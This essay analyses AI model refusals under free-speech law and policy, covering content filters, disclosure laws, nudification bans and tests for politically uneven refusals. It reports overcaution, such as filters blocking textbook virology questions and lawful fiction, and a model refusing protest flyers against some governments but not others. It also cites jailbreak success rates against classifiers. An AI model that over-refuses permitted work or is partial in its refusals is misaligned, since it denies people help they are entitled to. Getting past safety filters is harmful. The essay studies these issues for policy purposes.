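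The defender can add that the user remains free to speak or to try another model. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) gives an example of trying other models. Microsoft's Copilot would not summarise a magazine article about Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in the Gaza war, and cited "blocked content". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarised it, and anyone could read the article itself. This was one user's experience, though Copilot refused again when El Touny repeated the request later.

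### The argument from private power

El Touny replies by asking about someone whose employer or country allows only Copilot. The question leads to a broader argument that much of what people read and write now passes through a few companies' models, which are built into search engines, word processors and office software. If the companies' rules are vague and their omissions are hard to see, the argument goes, they can shape public debate much as a state censor does, without being accountable to voters or courts. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues warn that such systems could become "algorithmic gatekeepers of public discourse".

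Whether providers refuse the same things matters more than how few providers there are. On the disputed questions in the 2025 test, Grok wrote every post that other models declined. But all four models in the Princeton chapter took the opposite side from the one requested on some posts about LGBT issues, for example when asked to say that bisexual people should feel ashamed. Sexual fiction could become similarly hard to obtain if app stores or payment companies put the same pressure on every developer. Switching providers would then help users little, however many there were.

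The claim about built-in models is the most persuasive part of the argument. People choose a word processor for its features or because their employer bought it, and seldom consider its maker's views on sex or war. An employee who may use only one approved assistant can't switch when it refuses. But the employer chose that restriction, and employers have long restricted what staff do with office equipment. A journalist or researcher whose job includes reading about violence has a stronger complaint than someone who wants erotica on a work laptop.

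There is good evidence that the rules are vague. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues examined the companies' terms of service and usage policies in mid-2025. Seven of the eight prohibited hate speech, but only Mistral AI gave a definite list of the groups it protected, and none gave a clear reason for the restriction. DeepSeek's terms banned "offensive" or "vulgar" content, which could cover most stand-up comedy. The researchers applied a human rights standard designed for states, so a company can fail it without treating anyone badly. They also assessed the rules for users, while documents such as the Model Spec give more detail about what the model should write. Even so, a user who reads the terms before asking for a crude joke often cannot predict whether the model will write it.

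Hidden omissions are a serious problem when a user is looking for information, because someone who reads a biography with an accusation left out does not know to look for it. The reversed posts are less insidious, because the person who asked for a post arguing "no" can see that it argues "yes", even though the reason is hidden.

These premises support a complaint about refusals that users cannot predict, cannot see or cannot avoid by switching providers. They do not show that every refusal by a large company is censorship. Messina argues that power affects whether an act of private censorship is wrong. A developer has little power over a user who can get the same story elsewhere in a minute.

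### Withholding help and forbidding speech

A ban leaves people worse off than if the censor did not exist, whereas a refusal seems only to leave them where they were before they asked, still able to write for themselves. This distinction is harder to defend once most other people use AI to write, because those who are refused may then be at a disadvantage.

Suppose two groups disagree about a proposed homeless shelter and write to the city council. A model drafts each letter for one group in a minute but refuses to help the other, whose members need twenty minutes per letter. In two hours, a volunteer in the first group can send 120 letters, while a volunteer in the second can send six. Councillors will get a distorted impression of local opinion even though nobody has forbidden anything.

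A legislature that imposed that handicap would be burdening speech, as Minnesota did when it taxed newspaper ink and paper. But the second group may be able to use a different model, whereas a newspaper could not escape the tax by changing suppliers. No one will punish the group's members for the six letters they do send.

Withholding help therefore remains different from forbidding speech, but the practical difference shrinks as alternatives disappear. It also depends on the person. A fluent writer who is refused help with a flyer loses a few minutes, but someone writing in a second language, or whose disability makes typing slow, may not produce the flyer at all. The shelter example is unfair mainly because only one side gets help, whereas a rule against sexual fiction applies to everyone who asks for such fiction.

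American courts may well accept a slower way of finding information as adequate. In the San Jose case, Google, Meta and TikTok challenged California's limits on personalised feeds for minors. They argued that the law burdened young users' right to receive information because searching such an enormous collection of videos is a poor substitute for a personalised feed. Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) because minors could still search for whatever they wanted. He distinguished *United States v. Playboy* (2000), in which a federal law had led most cable operators to make sexual programming unavailable for two-thirds of the day.

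Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights, Users’ Interests*, treats the loss of an efficient way to find lawful content as a harm to minors. The objection would be stronger if the loss were of help with writing, because a person can eventually find the same video by searching but may write a worse letter without help, or give up.

### Deciding the fiction case

A company that refuses to write lawful sexual fiction under its own policy is not wrongfully censoring the user, provided that it says so plainly and the user has other ways to get or write the story. The user is asking the company to write something new, and the company has as much right to decline as a ghostwriter does. Even if the refusal counts as censorship on Messina's definition, it is permissible because the user remains free to write, read and publish the same material.

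Whether a refusal counts as censorship is less clear when the user wrote the text. Suppose a novelist's word processor has a built-in assistant that corrects the punctuation in a manuscript but skips the chapter with a sex scene. The company is treating someone else's lawful text worse because of its subject, in a tool the novelist may have bought for other reasons. This falls well short of suppression, because the chapter still exists and another editor can correct it. But the company has a weaker reason to refuse than if it were asked to write the scene, since correcting a comma hardly makes it the author.

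Open-weight models make the developer's position easier to defend. Their developers publish the weights, so people can run the models on their own computers and retrain them to refuse less often. A novelist with a suitable computer can use a modified version that will write or edit almost anything, and no company can later withdraw that copy.

Open-weight models are a limited alternative. They are not always permissive as released. Alibaba's Qwen3, which refused the most in the 2025 test, is open-weight. Many licences also restrict what people may do with the model. Running a good one takes money or skill, although some companies will host a modified version for a fee. Open-weight models don't help an employee who may use only the approved assistant, or someone who needs the most capable model available for accurate help with law or medicine, though a somewhat weaker model is usually adequate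 for erotica.

### Making companies publish their rules

Requiring developers to publish their refusal rules would help users choose a model before they depend on it. But such a law would compel companies to speak, which raises a constitutional difficulty. California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, is a current test of how much disclosure a state can require. It requires developers to post a general summary of their training data, including its sources, approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material.

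xAI sued to block the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the result may turn on which of three tests applies. Strict scrutiny is the usual test for a law that dictates what someone must say. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts use the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The *Zauderer* test for factual and uncontroversial disclosures is the easiest to satisfy.

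In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that California has since made the same argument on appeal. But Bernal applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, which the Supreme Court has used only for misleading advertising, and he warned that xAI might still win. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him on November 18. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

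Supporters of the law make the argument from private power. In its brief to the appeals court, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues that transparency laws can break up technology companies' "information monopolies" and let people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against corporate concentration, joined a brief on the same side. But the fiction writer would learn very little from a summary of training data about why a model refused. The refusal rules would be more useful but are also more sensitive, because they contain a company's judgments about sex, race and politics.

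An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, from 2024, suggests how to write such a law. The court blocked a California statute that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech, racism and misinformation. It applied strict scrutiny because the statute required companies to address politically contentious categories. But it suggested that a state could make them disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. By that reasoning, a state could probably require a developer to post the refusal rules it already uses, but would have trouble requiring it to define hate speech or assess its own bias.

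### Notices and appeals

A notice at the moment of refusal would help the user more directly. It could state whether a filter or the model itself stopped the request, and which published rule applied. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that several providers already explain refusals and let users appeal account suspensions.

It is uncertain whether a state could require companies to explain refusals. The Florida and Texas laws in *Moody* required platforms to explain individual removals. One appeals court considered that too burdensome for companies that remove millions of posts, another upheld it, and the Supreme Court set both decisions aside. A chatbot can produce an explanation at almost no cost, which weakens the burden objection. Accuracy is a harder problem, because a company can record which filter blocked a request but may not know why a trained model declined. If the law requires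 a reason anyway, companies will provide plausible but invented ones. A safer law would require only that the company disclose the refusal and link to its rules.

Appeals work best for decisions with lasting effects, such as the loss of an account or an assistant's repeated refusal to edit a manuscript, because they give a human reviewer something to examine. Few people would wait two days for a reviewer to decide whether an assistant should have written a joke. For refusals like that, a company would do more good by collecting complaints and correcting the model for everyone. A law that let an outside reviewer order the company to write the text would also go further than a law requiring disclosure, because it would override the company's choice about what to say.

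### Treating developers as common carriers

A common carrier, such as a telephone company, must serve everyone on equal terms and has no control over lawful conversations. A similar duty would require AI developers to fulfil every lawful request, and it is the only one of these remedies that would guarantee the user a story.

The argument from private power also faces the greatest constitutional obstacle. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had attacked them. The law's defenders argued that a few owners controlled the press and shut out other views. The Court took that concern seriously but still held that the state could not tell editors what to print. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Court ruled that California could not make a utility put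 another group's message in its billing envelopes, even though the utility was a regulated monopoly. Private power may justify moral criticism, but under these cases it does not by itself allow the state to compel speech.

The best precedent for a carriage duty is *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring cable systems to carry local television stations. A cable operator controlled the line into the subscriber's home and could cut off a rival's signal. An AI developer does not have that control, because users can close its assistant and go to another website. The cable operator also only transmitted programmes that others had made, while an AI developer would have to produce the text itself.

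Davila's San Jose ruling helps show which refusals the First Amendment protects. He concluded that a company's ban on nudity or hate speech is protected because people have judged that material and written a rule against it, which makes the exclusion expressive. When an algorithm predicts that a user will enjoy cat videos, he reasoned, nobody at the company has expressed a view about the videos, so the First Amendment probably doesn't apply. California's law did not regulate content moderation, so his comments about it were not necessary to the result, but they follow *Tornillo* closely.

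Masnick objects that Davila relied on a question the Supreme Court had left undecided in *Moody*. The companies have appealed, and Davila has refused to suspend the law in the meantime, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). If his distinction survives, a developer will find it easy to defend a written ban on sexual fiction as its own expression, but harder to defend an unexplained refusal that emerged from training, since nobody wrote a rule for it. The comparison is imperfect because Davila was considering feeds that follow a user's habits, and a learned refusal may still reflect values that the developer tried to teach the model.

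Under his reasoning, a developer that publishes precise rules gives users the information they need but also gives its own lawyers better evidence that each exclusion was an editorial judgment. Disclosure could therefore make a later carriage law even harder to defend.

A state could instead use consumer protection law to hold companies to their specific promises. If a developer advertises that adults can use its model to write sexual fiction, but the model regularly refuses, an agency could challenge the advertisement. The company would still be free to change its rule.

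## Filters against dangerous and unlawful content

A company that won't let its model write sexual fiction is deciding what kind of product to sell. Its reason for filtering dangerous content is usually weightier, since somebody could get hurt. Whether that risk justifies a particular block depends on what the filter caught.

These filters catch some speech that the First Amendment does not protect, such as sexual images of children and threats of violence. They also catch information that helps people commit crimes, such as instructions for building a weapon or breaking into a computer. American law protects this information only in some circumstances. The filters also catch lawful technical knowledge that resembles dangerous information, such as the answer to a virology student's coursework question.

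### Abuse images and threats

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of children even when the images are not legally obscene, mainly because producing them involves abusing a child. That reason doesn't apply when no real child is involved, so the Court later protected "virtual" images. A picture that puts a real child's face on an adult's body is harder to classify. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals declined to call such a picture unprotected, because nobody had abused a child to make it. The court still upheld the conviction, finding that the law served a compelling interest in protecting the child from the picture's lasting harm and passed strict scrutiny.

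Lawful users lose almost nothing when a filter blocks this material, but the filter can also flag a lawful picture by mistake. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google had closed the account of a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's groin for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

Threats are harder to filter because the words alone do not make a threat. Under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the state must prove that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. A novelist who writes a kidnapper's letter is not making a threat, and neither is a frightened person who pastes a threatening message into a chatbot to ask whether to call the police. A filter based only on wording will block both texts.

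### When the law protects instructions for a crime

*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) sets the rule for speech that urges people to break the law. Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, for telling a filmed rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that a state may punish such speech only if the speaker means to produce lawless action, the action is imminent, and the speech is likely to bring it about.

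The *Brandenburg* test is a poor fit for instructions on making a poison, because they need not urge anyone to act and the reader may wait months before using them. If it were the only test, the First Amendment would protect almost every criminal manual.

Courts use a separate exception for speech that is itself part of a crime. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), a union picketed a Kansas City ice company to make it stop selling to non-union peddlers, an arrangement that state law prohibited as a restraint of trade. The Supreme Court held that the picketers could not escape the law just because they had used words. The same reasoning covers a robber's note to a bank teller, or an accomplice who reads out the code for an alarm. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court said that speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act is unprotected. The exception has to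 stay about that narrow, or a legislature could make it a crime to publish a fact and then argue that the speech was unprotected because it was part of the crime.

The best-known case about instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired him, hoping to inherit the money from the boy's medical settlement. Perry had ordered *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers published by Paladin Press, and followed many of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued Paladin. A trial judge ruled for the publisher under *Brandenburg*, but the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, let the suit continue. It reasoned that a detailed manual could amount to aiding and abetting murder, which the First Amendment does not protect.

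*Rice* is a weaker precedent than its facts suggest. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book to plan murders. Hardly any publisher or AI developer would concede that. The court thought a jury could infer that intent from the book's content and marketing, but the parties settled before trial.

In *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, Volokh (2005) notes that many useful works make some crime easier, including chemistry textbooks, news reports about how a fraud worked, and papers on software flaws. He doubts that intent is a good way to sort them, since juries would have to guess at motives and cautious writers would leave out lawful material. In broad terms, he would let the government punish someone who gives such information to one person or a few people, knowing that they will probably use it for a crime. He would protect publication to the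 general public unless the information had almost no lawful use, like a stolen password, or could help cause extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack. The exception for extraordinarily serious harm would cover much of what the judge feared in the hydrogen bomb case.

A 1999 federal statute similarly distinguishes between recipients. It forbids teaching people to make bombs or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the particular person being taught intends to use it for one.

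Under either approach, instructions written for one person have a weaker claim to protection than a published book. Paladin sold the same text to thousands of buyers, including crime novelists, and suppressing it deprived all of them of the book, whereas refusing a user who has just described a plan to kill a neighbour deprives no other reader of anything. That user has also disclosed a purpose, which a book publisher rarely learns. A model can also adapt its instructions to the materials the person has and explain what went wrong with the last attempt, and beginners often fail because they lack such help.

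But most users never state a purpose, and when one does, the company may learn of it only if its software flags the conversation. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about aiding and abetting rather than free speech, the Supreme Court refused to hold platforms liable for a terrorist attack merely because they knew that members of Islamic State were among their users. A developer's general awareness that some customers are criminals probably isn't enough for liability either. Courts have not yet decided whether an automated flag that no employee has read counts as the company's knowledge.

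The distinction is still a sensible guide for developers. It is much easier to defend a filter that checks the whole conversation and blocks practical help towards a harm the user has made clear than one that blocks a subject regardless of who asks or why.

### How many harmless requests a filter can justify blocking

In a hypothetical example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the other 999,900. It therefore stops 95 malicious requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones.

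Even with a filter that catches 95% of malicious requests, only one in every 54 blocked requests is malicious. This is because malicious requests are rare, not because the filter is badly built. A company that treated each block as evidence of bad intent would mostly be accusing innocent people.

Whether 5,000 mistakes are too many depends on the harm that the 95 correct blocks prevent. Suppose a wrongly blocked answer costs the user $2 in lost time. The mistakes cost $10,000 in total, so the filter is worth having if answering a malicious request would cause more than about $105 of harm on average ($10,000 divided by 95). This should include only harm that the person could not have done as easily with a library book or another model.

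If a model's advice on petty fraud led to a $1,000 loss in one case out of 20, the average harm would be $50, and a filter against that advice would do more damage than it prevented. For biological weapons, a one-in-a-million chance that answering leads to an attack costing $10 billion would make the average harm $10,000 per malicious request, nearly a hundred times what is needed for a filter to prevent more damage than it does.

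Anyone can use this kind of calculation to justify blocking anything by multiplying a large enough disaster by a made-up probability. The probability therefore needs evidence, such as trials of whether novices do better at laboratory tasks with the model's help. The number of malicious requests matters just as much. If one request in a million were malicious instead of 100, the same filter would need to prevent over $10,000 of harm per malicious request to break even.

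Developers can also reduce the losses from mistakes. Verified access might restore full answers to 3,000 of the 5,000 people, but let one malicious user obtain credentials. Alternatively, everyone who is blocked could get a partial answer that explains the principle but omits the practical steps. If a partial answer is worth three-quarters of a full one to legitimate users, their loss falls to 50 cents each. If it also gives a malicious user a tenth of the help they wanted, each successful block prevents only nine-tenths of the harm.

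| Design | Malicious requests restricted | Legitimate requests restricted | Cost to legitimate users | Harm per malicious request needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full block | 95 | 5,000 | $10,000 | $105 |
| Verified access | 94 | 2,000 | $4,000 | $43 |
| Partial answers | 95 | 5,000 | $2,500 | $29 |
| Both | 94 | 2,000 | $1,000 | $12 |

The table makes verification look better than it is, because it leaves out the time people spend proving who they are and the privacy they give up. It also doesn't show that the remaining 2,000 are likely to be students, amateurs and people at institutions the developer has never heard of.

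### What developers publish about their filters

Anthropic has published the most detailed error rates. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested filters trained on written rules. An earlier prototype had resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Of 10,000 automatically generated attempts to extract prohibited answers, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded when the improved filters were added. These filters increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by about 24%.

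A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a design that uses less compute in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A light filter screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one, which judges the answer in the context of the conversation. This version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In the invented example, that rate would mean about 500 mistakes instead of 5,000, and the filter would break even at around $11 of harm per malicious request.

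OpenAI also works in stages. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation is about biology, followed by a reasoning model that judges whether the answer falls into a prohibited category. The company offered a less restricted version to vetted life scientists. It also trained GPT-5 to give partial answers. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI explain that they stopped teaching the model to classify each request as acceptable or not, and instead rewarded the most helpful answer that stayed within the safety rules. They found that this made the model safer and more useful on questions with peaceful and harmful uses, and that its remaining mistakes were less serious. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, but the result is plausible, because a model that must either answer fully or refuse will often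 choose badly when a question is ambiguous.

The low percentages don't show how unevenly the mistakes fall. They are shares of all traffic, most of which is emails, recipes and computer code that no biology filter would block. If 10,000 of a million requests concern virology and all 5,000 mistakes fall on them, the filter has an error rate of 0.5% but blocks half of those requests. Users would learn much more from error rates for each subject.

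Claude Fable 5's filter still blocks virology, so a student with a legitimate virology question is almost certain to be blocked, whatever the average rate of wrongful blocks across all users. Anthropic's looser safeguards for verified scientists help professionals most, because a company can check a laboratory's address more easily than a student's motives.

Developers have less precise evidence about the danger than about the filters. Anthropic first applied stronger protections of this kind to a new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons, but said it could no longer clearly rule that out. Models have improved a lot since then, so caution is easier to justify now, but a company that acts on what it can't rule out should keep checking whether the risk is real.

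### Deciding the virology case

When Anthropic's filter blocks a student's question about how a virus enters cells, it withholds a harmless answer that is in any textbook. Considered alone, the block is a mistake. Anthropic can still be justified in running the filter, because an attack with an engineered virus could kill enormous numbers of people and the company can't yet reliably tell dangerous questions from similar harmless ones.

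The mistake is tolerable because the student loses little. The labelled answer from the fallback model, Claude Opus 5, is a partial answer in the sense of the example, and for coursework it is probably close to a full one. The student also has textbooks, teachers and other developers' models. The filter may be censorship on Messina's definition, but it is not wrongful.

The judgment would change if the student got no answer, or if Anthropic hid the change of model. It is also weaker for a doctoral student who needs the best model for research but has no laboratory of their own to vouch for them. It depends, too, on Anthropic continuing to narrow the filter. Blocking nearly all biology was defensible for a few weeks after a launch, while the company learned how people used the model, but it would have been hard to defend as a permanent policy.

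Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm would not justify a law requiring the same filter, because the exception covers information that could actually help someone cause a pandemic, and the filter also blocks material that its classifier wrongly flags.

### Minnesota's law against nudification

Minnesota legislators have taken a different approach to fake nude images of real people by regulating the tools that make them. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users add an intimate part to an image or video, or adding one for them, if a reasonable person would believe that it belonged to the identifiable individual shown. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their losses, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

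Minnesota legislators voted 197 to 1 for the bill on nudification after hearing from three women whose pictures the same man had nudified. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), all three knew and trusted him. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, testified that he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and made images of more than 80 other women. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work.

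Their testimony helps explain why the state did not rely on existing laws against sharing such images. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* explains that the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images on request since May 2026. Removal helps only after a victim has found the image, and it does not stop someone from making such images and keeping them. The scale also matters. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

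xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, and the US Justice Department later filed in its support, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. xAI does not defend nudification. It told the appeals court that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against it, and it has sued users whom it accuses of getting around them, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported.

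The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answers xAI's claim that the law is overbroad by arguing that the company has no speech at stake. It says that users create the images, xAI merely supplies a tool, and xAI cannot speak for users whom it bans and sues. This argument has some force against a company that wants to invoke its users' right to nudify people. It is much weaker against the most important complaint, that a nervous developer will also switch off ordinary photo editing, because xAI and its users both want to avoid that.

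The state also calls the law content-neutral because it regulates what a tool can do. It borrows a federal court's comparison between selling software that breaks copyright locks and selling lock picks for burgling bookshops. But unlike a lock pick, the tool makes pictures, and Minnesota's law applies only when the finished picture shows certain parts of a body. Courts should probably treat the law as content-based and apply strict scrutiny.

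Minnesota's nudification law could still be upheld. xAI accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in preventing the spread of nonconsensual fake nude images. *Anderson*, which binds the Minnesota trial court, applied strict scrutiny and upheld a law against fake images of children. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's supreme court applied the same test and upheld a criminal law against sharing private sexual images without consent. Before the Eighth Circuit put the nudification law on hold, Judge Frank had found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State".

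### Whether Minnesota's law is overbroad

A court can strike down all of Minnesota's law for overbreadth only if it does the weighing that *Moody* required and finds that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the rest. Several of the law's applications are hard to defend.

The statute has no exception for consent. If an adult uploads a photograph of herself and asks for a nude version, the service may not make it, even though the picture itself is lawful. The statute also forbids a surgeon's software from showing a patient how her breast might look after reconstruction.

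The definition of an intimate part is also broad. It comes from the state's criminal code and includes the inner thigh, so on a literal reading a shop's app could break the law by showing a customer in a swimsuit. The law goes beyond full nudity because less revealing images can also cause harm. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* describes a woman who posted a fully clothed photo and woke to find that Grok had turned it into a revealing bikini picture. She was severely distressed and missed work trying to get it removed. But she objected to something done without her consent, and the shop's customer has consented.

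Liability doesn't depend on fault either, since the statute mentions neither knowledge nor reasonable precautions. If a service blocked 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts, a million attempts would still produce 100 images and penalties of up to $50 million. The easiest way to remove that risk is to stop editing pictures of people. A court could soften the rule by reading "allow" to require at least a failure by the company to take reasonable care.

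The law would not cover most satirical caricatures, because an image must be realistic enough to make a reasonable person believe it is real. The law also exempts tools that require "technical skill", meaning that the user needs substantial individual skill and judgment to control the result. A skilled editor can therefore still make a convincing fake of a senator with ordinary software, while an amateur satirist can't do the same with a chatbot. The exemption reduces the law's effect on art but leaves some victims unprotected.

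These problems don't make the whole statute substantially overbroad. Nudification tools mostly serve people who want pictures of someone who has not agreed. The state gave the court material from the anti-violence group RAINN, which reports that fewer than half of the apps in one study asked about consent. Medical previews and swimsuit apps are a small share by comparison, and a court can protect them by forbidding the state to apply the law to images made with consent. The legislature could protect them better by adding a consent exception and a defence for companies with good safeguards.

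### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act that has applied since December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers AI systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

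A provider, the EU's term for the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the rule if the system is meant to produce such material. It also breaks the rule if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. A business or other organisation that uses somebody else's system breaks the rule only if it does so to make the prohibited material.

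| | Minnesota | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What the image shows | An intimate part, including the inner thigh, that the original did not show | Exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity |
| Consent of an adult in the picture | Makes no difference | Takes the picture outside the ban |
| A general tool with good safeguards | No express defence | Complies |
| Maximum penalty | $500,000 for each access, download or use | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies |

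Instead of applying a separate overbreadth doctrine, European courts ask whether a restriction on expression is proportionate, which addresses many of the same concerns. In the recitals reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislature argues that the ban is proportionate because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people and only providers who lack adequate safeguards. The recitals also exclude cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, medical simulations, and clothing try-on apps that show intimate parts only with consent. Changing the background of an existing nude photograph is not covered either, because it exposes nothing new.

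The law's text mostly supports the legislature's praise for it, though that praise is weak evidence on its own. A provider that took sensible precautions does not break the law just because one user got past them. This fits the EU Court's approach in the Polish copyright case, where it accepted mandatory filtering that could adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material.

The ban still has drawbacks. The developer of a general chatbot usually can't tell whether the person in a photograph has consented, so it will probably block all requests to undress anyone, including lawful ones. Under the recitals, services designed for such images are expected to collect proof of consent, and those services may become the only places where a consenting adult can get such an image. "Reasonable and adequate" is also vague, and a company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover will read it cautiously.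 The ban has no exemption for a realistic nude that mocks a politician, even if it is obviously a joke. The ban probably wouldn't help the woman in the bikini picture, because the recitals exclude partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts.

Those defects are tolerable in a law aimed at a serious harm. The European ban is not seriously overbroad and is better drafted than Minnesota's, though it gives less protection to victims of milder images.

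### Deciding the photograph case

A service is right to block a request to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude image if that person has not consented. A statute requires this block, so the government has to justify it. It can do so because the image harms someone who did not choose to be involved, and the user can still express any opinion, argument or fact in another way.

A fake nude of an adult does not automatically fall into any established category of unprotected speech, unless it is obscene or defames the person by passing as real. Restrictions on such images are therefore better justified on the ground that a carefully written law can meet strict scrutiny, as in *Casillas*, than on the ground that the First Amendment doesn't apply.

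If the user is the adult in the photograph, Minnesota has no good reason to forbid the picture, and European law permits it. The developer may still refuse under its own policy, as it may refuse to write sexual fiction, and it has more reason to refuse here because it can't easily check who is in the picture. If it refuses, it should tell the user that the rule is the company's and not a legal requirement.

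## Restrictions on political viewpoints

Filters against virology questions and nudified photographs block content because of how someone could use it. A flyer against the King of Thailand contains only a political opinion, but Gemini 3 Pro refused to write one, although it wrote similar flyers against other heads of state. It therefore helped critics of some governments and not others, whereas refusing all protest flyers would have treated them equally.

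### Changing one thing in the request

The simplest way to test whether a restriction depends on viewpoint is to send a model the same request twice, changing only the target or the side. A model that won't write a flyer against any president probably restricts protest material as a subject. If it will write one against one president but not another, it treats their critics differently.

A tester can check for a viewpoint restriction by asking a model to praise a leader and then to criticise the same leader. A model that won't write anything about the Thai monarchy, flattering or hostile, is restricting a narrow subject, but one that will write a birthday tribute to the king and not a complaint about him is restricting a viewpoint.

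American judges have also had trouble distinguishing content-based restrictions from viewpoint-based ones. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a District of Columbia law that banned signs near an embassy if they brought its government into "public odium". The lead opinion called the law content-based but not viewpoint-based because it protected all foreign governments alike, even though it allowed signs praising them. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), however, the Court treated a rule against disparaging trademarks as viewpoint-based.

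Two answers can also differ by chance or for reasons other than politics. Models are trained on far more English text about Donald Trump than about the King of Cambodia, and protesting carries risks in Riyadh that it doesn't in London. Translating a request changes which training text the model draws on. The result also depends on whether the tester counts a bland or evasive answer as a refusal.

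Refusals of harmful requests are especially easy to confuse with restrictions on political viewpoints. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined a public collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them, largely because many asked for something harmful. Refusals of the harmful prompts are weak evidence that a model restricts views on Chinese politics.

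In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate refusals triggered by a political subject from refusals triggered by a harmful request. They started partly from a collection of prompts about China and rewrote each prompt for other countries, including France, Russia and the United States. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused the version about China and answered the one about France. They also reduced each prompt to its topics and asked only whether the model could answer questions about them. A model that refuses even this is probably reacting to the subject, since the question contains no harmful request. Most of the seven models refused some of these questions. But a language model rewrote the prompts, so the versions may differ in more than the country.

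### Ten models and ten governments

In March 2026, Oversight Board researchers applied the test to targets on a larger scale, sending seven requests about ten jurisdictions to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Five of the jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) either have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

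In each place, the researchers named four targets: a leader, the leader's office, an institution such as the House of Lords, and the government as a whole. They sent every request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia. Excluding technical failures, they collected 13,524 answers. An automated classifier labeled each answer as refusal or compliance and agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

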